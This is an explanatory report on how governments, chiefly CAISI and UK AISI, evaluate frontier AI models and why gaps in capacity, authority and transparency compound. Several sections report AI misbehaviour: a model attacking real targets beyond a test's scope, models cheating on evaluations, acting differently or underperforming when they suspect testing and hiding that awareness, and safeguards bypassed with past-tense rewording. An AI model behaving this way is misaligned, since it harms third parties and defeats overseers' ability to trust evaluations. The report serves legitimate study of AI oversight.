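# The US government's capacity to assess frontier AI models, and why gaps in capacity, authority and transparency compound one another

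## What it means for a government to characterise an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an experiment, whereas older systems did one job, such as sorting mail. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws take years to pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt a useless or even harmful rule, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

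Characterising an AI model means establishing with evidence what it can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, and what risks follow. When a developer announces a stronger model, officials need this information for ordinary decisions, such as whether federal agencies should buy the model or whether power companies need a warning about new kinds of cyberattack. The developer usually provides test scores and a safety report, but a government that can characterise the model itself does not have to rely on the developer's claims.

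Several bodies now do all or part of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was renamed in autumn 2026. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the science ministry, tests leading models before and after release and tells policymakers what the models can do. The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). METR is an American nonprofit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts it among the outside evaluators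 that have working relationships with AI companies.

### Capability, propensity, safeguard and risk

A model's capabilities are the tasks it can perform under given conditions, and how well it can perform them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a more precise definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". This definition separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). A model that repeatedly breaks into a test network can clearly do so. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have held back, or the tester may have given it poor instructions or too little computing time. Failure is therefore much weaker evidence than success, so testers put considerable effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability.

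Propensities are what a model tends to do with its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive arrangement and still produce bad ones because it favours one gender or age group when assigning responsibility, a failure that a capability test would not explain.

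Abilities and tendencies also differ in that more ability never hurts, whereas a tendency can do damage by being too weak or too strong. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A timid model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so only a moderately cautious model chooses the second option.

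Romero-Alvarado and colleagues express this mathematically. The standard model for a capability, borrowed from the theory of human testing, gives the chance of success as P = σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it keeps rising as ability increases. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, to get P ∝ σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)). Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it falls between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. If U goes to infinity, so that no tendency is too strong, the formula reduces to the ordinary capability model.

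They then used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies. Propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted the models' behaviour on tasks outside that set, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that a government that measures only capabilities is missing something it needs. It does much less to show that the tendencies governments worry about can be measured, because one of the four was a preference for red over blue, and the researchers deliberately chose easy questions so that ability would not get in the way. Propensity measurement is still new, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method to further traits with the help of psychologists and behavioural scientists, presents the result as support for future research.

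A safeguard is a measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or checking who may open an account. Safeguards need their own tests because they can fail even when the model's underlying capability hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past some refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The EU's Code of Practice (available at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed, asks signatories to consider whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A filter that works now may stop working within months if someone publishes a new way around it.

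Risk is the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Laboratory testing alone cannot establish it, because much of it depends on factors outside the model. A racing car is far faster than a delivery van, but on a closed track with a trained driver, it endangers hardly anyone else. An old van that pulls to the left and has worn brakes is much more dangerous outside a school at the end of the day. In this comparison, top speed corresponds to capability, the pull to the left to propensity, and the brakes to a safeguard. An inspector could measure all three in a garage but could not judge the risk without knowing who drives the vehicle and where.

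A weaker model that anyone can download and strip of its refusals may carry more risk than a very strong one that only a few vetted researchers can use. The Code of Practice lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of risk, along with 13 other entries that mostly concern a model's configuration and surroundings, such as the number of users, the release strategy, the level of human oversight, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

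Officials also need a point of comparison. A model adds little risk by supplying instructions that a patient person could already find with a search engine. The risk it does add is usually called marginal risk, and an uplift study tries to measure part of it by comparing how people perform a task with and without the model. NIST's draft guide to evaluating uplift is open for public comment until February 2027, so these methods, too, are still being developed.

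### Benchmarks, audits, standards and rules

Characterising an AI model is a separate activity from testing, auditing or regulating it, though it overlaps with all three. People often use those three terms as if they meant the same thing.

A benchmark is a standardised test that compares systems on a fixed set of tasks. It can only partly characterise a model, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* treats automated benchmarking as one type of evaluation. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement, and that it rests on a theory of what being capable at the task means. They show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions. Benchmarks also miss many problems. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer.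 The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals, so an official who had only the scores would have seen little sign of the change.

When auditors review a company's procedures, they check whether the company follows its own policies or an outside standard, for example whether it ran the tests it promised and whether the right committee approved the release. These checks are worthwhile, but a company can pass them by carrying out a weak set of tests exactly as planned, in which case the auditors will have learned little about the model.

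Setting standards means agreeing on how to do such work. Alongside its evaluations, CAISI develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards. A good standard makes results from different testers comparable, but it doesn't replace the testing itself.

Regulating means imposing duties and enforcing them. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the EU AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator could use some of these powers without learning anything about how a model behaves, for instance by fining a company that failed to hand over requested documents, while a testing body can characterise a model thoroughly and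 have no power to delay its release.

### Information asymmetry

Whichever of these activities a government takes up, it knows much less about frontier models than their developers do, a gap economists call information asymmetry. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during training and how the model did in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. Developers also hold the models themselves and the logs of how people use them, and they employ most of the people who could make sense of this material. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up".

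The US government had access to some earlier technologies because it had funded or taken part in their development. CSET points out that the government has no such involvement in frontier AI. Independent researchers can't rebuild a model to study it, because the best ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than those they offer to the public, so an agency that examines only models on the market may be studying one its developer has already surpassed.

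Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because companies have trade secrets to protect and publishing certain details would help thieves and attackers. But a government without legal powers of access sees only what developers choose to show it, and cannot easily tell whether their reasons for withholding the rest are good or merely convenient.

Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone can download their trained parameters, so officials can test them without permission. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Washington can therefore examine some Chinese models more freely than the unreleased models of American companies. But the weights come without the training data or usage logs.

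Companies also lack knowledge that governments have. CNAS observes that the private sector lacks both national-security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the nation. Weapons knowledge is the clearest example, since much of it is classified and a company's own testers may not recognise a dangerous answer. This is why the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, which neither the agency nor the company can do alone.

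### The gaps in capacity, authority and transparency

A government may fall short in three ways, which are easier to deal with if one keeps them apart.

The capacity gap concerns technical capacity, meaning the staff, access, computing power, facilities and independence that a government needs to characterise models itself. To give an idea of the scale, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. But much of what it learns about unreleased models comes through collaboration with the companies that make them.

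The authority gap concerns whether the state can obtain access or information, and whether it can act on what it finds. A law might oblige a company to hand over its test results without giving anyone the right to respond to them. In the United States, CNAS expects voluntary information-sharing to prove insufficient over time, as companies come to have more to lose from openness, and recommends that officials prepare a plan for mandatory sharing and testing. The EU AI Office is in nearly the opposite position from its British counterpart. It has formal powers, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement ahead. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

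The transparency gap concerns who receives information about a model. According to CSET, policymakers need to know how a company intends its model to behave, how closely the model matches that intention, what it can do, and how the company is preparing for national-security risks. CSET argues that much of this can be made public. Reports of harmful incidents and of the most advanced capabilities may need to go to a government body first, although CSET also sees strong reasons to publish even those. Disclosure to the government is therefore separate from disclosure to the public, since an agency can keep secret whatever a company tells it.

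Each gap may make the others harder to close. Officials who have no engineers on staff will not know which records to demand, even where the law entitles them to ask. A legislature that never hears what the testers found has little reason to fund more testers or give them any authority.

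## What tests can and cannot show about a model

A government that wants its own evidence about a model gets most of it from evaluations, which are structured tests of the model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Government testers have begun to agree on how to run them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, compares methods and has published a practical guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide covers only tests that software can score, but most of its advice applies more widely.

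### From a threat to a score

Testers begin by choosing a threat and narrowing it until they can measure it. "Cyberattacks" is too broad to test, but testers can build a task around whether a model can get from one compromised laptop to a small company's protected files without human help. The network advises evaluators to write down exactly what they mean to measure before they run anything, because that definition limits what they can claim afterwards. A model that does well on virology exam questions knows a lot of virology, but finding out whether it could help somebody in a laboratory requires a separate test. The guide also recommends deciding on the experiments, and even drafting the report, before work on the model begins, so that it is harder to adjust the question to fit the results.

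What testers can learn about a model depends on the access they get. They can use the public interface without special permission, as any customer would, but the developer's filters and the model's trained refusals still apply. When the model fails at a dangerous task, testers often can't tell whether it lacked the ability or the safeguards stopped it. A developer can remove this ambiguity by supplying a version with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them.

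Testers who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and study its internal activity as it runs (which evaluators call white-box access). The developer's internal records, such as usage logs, can show how the model behaves in real work, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. A developer may share some of these records but not the weights.

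Once the model is running, testers begin elicitation, in which they reword instructions, supply tools, and allow the model more reasoning to see what improves its performance. If they tune their instructions on the same tasks whose results they later report, the score will be too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Testers can avoid this by dividing the tasks into separate groups. With 200 tasks, they might explore freely on four, tune on 150, and leave the other 46 untouched until the final run.

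They then run the tasks, starting with small batches to catch bugs, and keep full logs of what the model did. They normally do this in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because a capable model can do real damage during a test. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, which was then its normal practice in cyber tests, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

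Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer, for instance whether the model retrieved a hidden string of text. For open-ended answers, evaluators often have another language model do the marking with a detailed rubric, and they need to compare a sample of its marks with human judgements. How evaluators combine repeated attempts also changes what they measure. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task each time it tries, its average score is 10 percent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 65 percent. The average is more useful to a company that wants a dependable assistant, while the 65 percent better reflects what an attacker who can easily try again could achieve.

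Testers also need a baseline to tell whether 10 percent on a hard test is a strong result or a poor one. They may give the same tasks to human experts or to earlier models whose real-world effects are already familiar.

Finally, to infer a risk, the testers have to combine their scores with evidence from outside the laboratory about users, targets and defences. The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations does cover analysis and reporting, but even a score with a narrow margin of error can lead to a very uncertain estimate of risk.

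### DeepSeek V4 Pro: how far behind, and at what?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is a good example of a completed assessment. In April 2026, CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI 2026). It ran the model on cloud processors with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the developer's published scores to check its set-up.

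Two of the nine benchmarks used questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. One was PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI that measures how well a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The scores below are the share of tasks solved, and the last row is CAISI's overall rating.

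| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
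| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall rating | All five | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

CAISI calculates the overall rating using the capability formula from the previous section with the steepness of the curve held fixed, p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is now the task's difficulty. It estimates the abilities and difficulties by fitting the formula to all the right and wrong answers, then rescales them so that 200 extra points multiply the odds of success by about three. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6, rated 199 points higher, should solve it about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

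DeepSeek's own figures put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows where much of the disagreement comes from. In mathematics, every model scores above 90 percent and DeepSeek beats Opus on all three contests, but it falls well behind on the cyber tasks and on both test sets the models were unlikely to have seen.

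CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had results, so it could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well. A different set, also fixed in advance, might still give a different lag. UK AISI looked only at cyber tasks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two estimates cover different fields and don't contradict each other, but an official who hears that a model is "eight months behind" should ask which abilities were tested.

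CAISI acknowledges that it estimated DeepSeek's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. It also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token budgets (limits on how much text a model may process on a task). CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It drew no conclusion about risk, and the evaluation's design would not have supported one.

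### Kimi K3: a capability found in one attempt out of ten

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came closer to assessing a specific threat. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The assessment appeared on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice before the planned date.

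One of the institutes' two tests was a public benchmark of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a recent software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

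From this, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators also noted that, unlike a real company's network, the range had no active defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and was designed to guarantee a way through.

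Two further limits affect the comparison with other models. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, so its overall cyber rating rests on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. The institutes also tested the closed American models without the system-level safeguards that the public versions have. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities, and an ordinary user would probably get less out of the American models than their scores suggest.

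### What a clean record proves

A single complete attack was enough to prove that Kimi K3 could carry one out. But officials often face results in which testers looked for a failure and found none.

Suppose that testers give a model 100 requests where a mistake would be serious, and it makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent of one another, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)^100. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

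(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model handles 100 test requests of one kind without failing, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on no more than about 3 percent of such requests. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If people then make a million such requests a day, a 3 percent failure rate means about 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 100 clean runs are too few to rule out 30,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need about three million clean runs.

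Even the 3 percent depends on the runs being independent. If the testers wrote only ten requests and ran each ten times, and the model handles a given request the same way every time, they have only ten independent observations. The upper bound then rises from 3 percent to about 26 percent. Less extreme versions of this problem are common, because requests written by one small team tend to resemble one another and a single bug can affect a whole batch of runs.

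The bound also applies only to conditions like those of the test. Testers who send a hundred polite requests in English learn little about how the model handles a long conversation in another language, or an attacker who spends a week looking for wording that works. NIST has published statistical guidance on a related problem and tried its approach on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the broader figure is usually larger because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population. Neither figure covers kinds of requests that the testers didn't think of.

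The same caution applies when failures do occur. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 come to 21 percent, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for that exact set-up is probably between 11 and 35 percent. But the task was an attack exercise, and the model had open internet access and no cyber safeguards, so the rate can't be used to estimate how many failures occur in ordinary use of Anthropic's models. Kimi K3's one success in ten is even less precise, since the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

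### Weak elicitation, leaked questions and artificial settings

Testers can reduce the uncertainty from a small sample by running more tests. But when a problem biases the results, more tests of the same kind make testers more confident in a wrong number without correcting it.

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing in a test changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. An evaluator who sets the cap low to save money may therefore report that a model lacks a dangerous ability that it would show with a higher cap. Technical faults can have a similar effect. The company hosting a model may serve a compressed or badly configured copy, and the average score alone may not reveal this. CAISI's check against DeepSeek's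 published result was a precaution against such faults.

Contamination, by contrast, tends to inflate scores, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Tests can also become saturated, when the leading models all score so high that the test no longer separates them, as with the mathematics contests in CAISI's table. Private questions help with contamination as long as they don't leak. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with large models that handle images as well as text, so it does not yet address the national-security threats that CAISI studies.

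Models can also score well by cheating, for example by finding a solution file left in the test environment. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators who look only at total scores will count runs where the model cheated as successes. They have to read the logs, or search them with software, to find out whether the model did the task.

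Tests can also overstate how well a model would perform in real use. Kimi K3 was tested on an undefended network, which probably made attacking easier than it would be at a company with a security team. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response by Princeton scholars to NIST's draft, used more than 500 benchmark runs to study how reliably 14 models perform. It describes its findings as preliminary, but consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their results in real use. An agency buying software needs a model that works nearly every time, but an agency worried about attacks has to take seriously even a model that works occasionally.

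### Evaluation awareness

A frontier model may recognise that it could be in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can make a model's behaviour in a test a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The study collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Its main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. However, the study asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

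Some newer models very often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by UK AISI in December 2026, reports findings from the institute's pre-deployment testing. According to an account of those findings in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or how often it acted on the possibility.

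It is harder to establish whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is thinner. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, had an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single artificial environment. Still, such a large drop from one added sentence is hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness is harmless.

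Anthropic has published its own measure for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavioural tests, and another model then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts passed the threshold, compared with 36 percent or less for three other recent models. It also criticises the company for saying little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. That criticism seems fair, because an official who knows how often awareness affected the transcripts, but not whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous, can only become less certain.

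A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias results in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it believes someone is checking, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a capability test, it might underperform on purpose. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by marking every result down.

Evaluators also cannot rely on a model to say when it recognizes a test. In UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington think tank IAPS. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests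 unreliable.

More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In an April 2026 experiment, UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took some steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

With white-box access, researchers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026), an outside evaluator, argues that without deeper access governments may soon find it hard to check claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Apollo has an obvious interest in evaluators getting more access, but its argument is sound, because a tester who sees only a model's answers has little chance of detecting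 awareness that the model does not put into words.

### Whether such tests can guide policy

A sceptic could take all this as a reason to keep evaluations out of policy. Scores change with the computing budget, old test questions leak, simulated networks have no defenders, and the model may detect that it is being tested. The sceptic might add that if two competent teams can honestly disagree by half a year about how far one model lags behind another, an official who restricts a model because of a test is presenting a guess as a measurement. False reassurance would be worse, because a government that tests a model, finds nothing and says so publicly may leave people less careful than if it had never run the test.

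These weaknesses undermine some conclusions much more than others. To show that a model has a dangerous capability, testers need a genuine success under conditions that resemble the threat. They should check the logs for cheating and contamination, and report what help the model had. After that, poor elicitation only strengthens their case, because better elicitation would have produced more successes. Kimi K3's one completed attack in ten justified warning small organisations with weak defences, even though nobody knows the true success rate, but it would not have justified telling a well-defended bank to expect a breach.

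Bad behaviour in a test has similar force even when the model may have thought the setting was unreal, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary is dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, regardless of whether the model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

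Comparisons between models are also fairly reliable. If testers give two models the same tasks, tools and budget, many of the test's flaws affect both, so the difference between their scores can be informative even when neither score is on its own. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The exact rate in real use remains unknown, but knowing about the increase helps anyone deciding how closely to supervise the newer model. Evaluation awareness makes such comparisons less reliable when only one model detects that it is being tested.

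Sceptics are largely right that tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. To argue that a capability is absent, a government has to show that its testers tried hard enough, with enough computing and deep enough access, that the tasks covered the realistic routes to harm, and that the model did not perform below its ability. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about cyberattacks. The argument is easiest to make when a model falls far short even on simple versions of the task, and it gets harder as models improve. It can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because someone may later build better tools around it. For the strongest current models, clean results show only that these testers, with this access and this budget, did not find the capability.

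## What a government needs in order to test models

When a test finds no problems in a model, how much that result can be trusted depends on who ran the test, what they had access to and how much computing power they could pay for. For trustworthy results, a government needs specialist staff, access to models before release, and plenty of computing power. It also needs secure facilities, knowledge of real threats, steady leadership and funding, independence from the companies it tests, and a way to get its findings to decision-makers.

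UK AISI is the most useful case because it was the first state body set up for this work and has published much of it. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in November 2023, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, by ministerial decision, without legislation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, nearly two years of funding at its current £66 million a year. Even before that announcement, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

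### Staff, access and computing power

Suppose a ministry without specialists pays a contractor to run a standard cyber benchmark, and the contractor reports that a new model solved 12 percent of the tasks. The score alone doesn't show officials whether the model is weak or the contractor ran the test badly. People who can tell the difference have usually built such tests themselves, and AI companies want to hire them too.

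The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) attributes UK AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation from companies and access to talent, and calls for the government to protect both. The institute's founders designed it to run like a start-up inside government. It has also recruited from the intelligence services. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

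Testers need to see a model before its release, while the developer can still fix faults. On release day, even good testers can do little more than warn the public, because people are already using the model and nobody can recall downloaded weights. UK AISI has reportedly found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

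Some of UK AISI's findings appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is decent evidence that UK AISI finds vulnerabilities the developers missed, but weaker evidence that CAISI doesn't. Developers choose what to publish, and CAISI works on national-security threats, so it may report faults that no public card would mention.

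UK AISI has no legal right to these models and gets access by agreement. By February 2026 it had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has also announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Companies have reason to cooperate because they get expert testing, benefit from the government's knowledge of threats, and can tell customers that a state body has examined the model.

But developers can also refuse access. In 2024 Computer Weekly described reports by Politico that UK AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the voluntary promises made at Bletchley Park. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and identifies a related weakness: nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses. A list of the models UK AISI has tested therefore doesn't show how many it asked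 for and did not get.

Computing power limits how many times testers can run a test. Kimi K3, the Chinese model discussed in the previous section, completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was one in ten, testers with enough computing power for only three attempts would have had a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of seeing no success. That chance falls to 35 percent with ten attempts and about 4 percent with 30. A laboratory with less computing power could therefore have run the same test competently and reported no successes.

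Where a model runs can also affect whether a test stays private. A closed model normally stays on its developer's servers, so the developer may be able to see the questions. Testers can avoid this with an open-weight model if they have enough processors of their own to run it.

### Secure facilities and knowledge of threats

A government needs a safe place to run dangerous tests. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, it had skilled staff, a cooperative developer and enough computing power, but it had left the internet connection on, and the model attacked real targets. A testing body must also guard any weights a developer lends it, because a thief who copied them would have the same model as if they had been stolen from the company.

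Some tests also require classified computers, because officials can't type a secret question about a weapon into an ordinary commercial server. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, Mahmood (2026) argues that shortages of classified computing delay or kill AI projects in federal agencies. Mahmood is writing about agencies that want to use AI, but testers with secret questions would need the same computers.

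Without knowledge of real threats, testers may spend months on a danger no attacker cares about, or fail to recognise a dangerous answer from the model. UK AISI gets some of this knowledge from other parts of the state. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, said in a written answer to Parliament that the institute works with the national security community. Transformer also reports a partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks.

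The centre receives reports of attacks that no laboratory would see. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that it had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some of that increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Testers can still learn from the reports which techniques attackers use, and build tasks around those techniques.

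### Continuity without a legal basis

UK AISI has survived under three prime ministers from two parties. Burnham, who leads a Labour government, praised the Conservative Sunak for creating it. In the US, by contrast, the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen leader after four days, according to Transformer.

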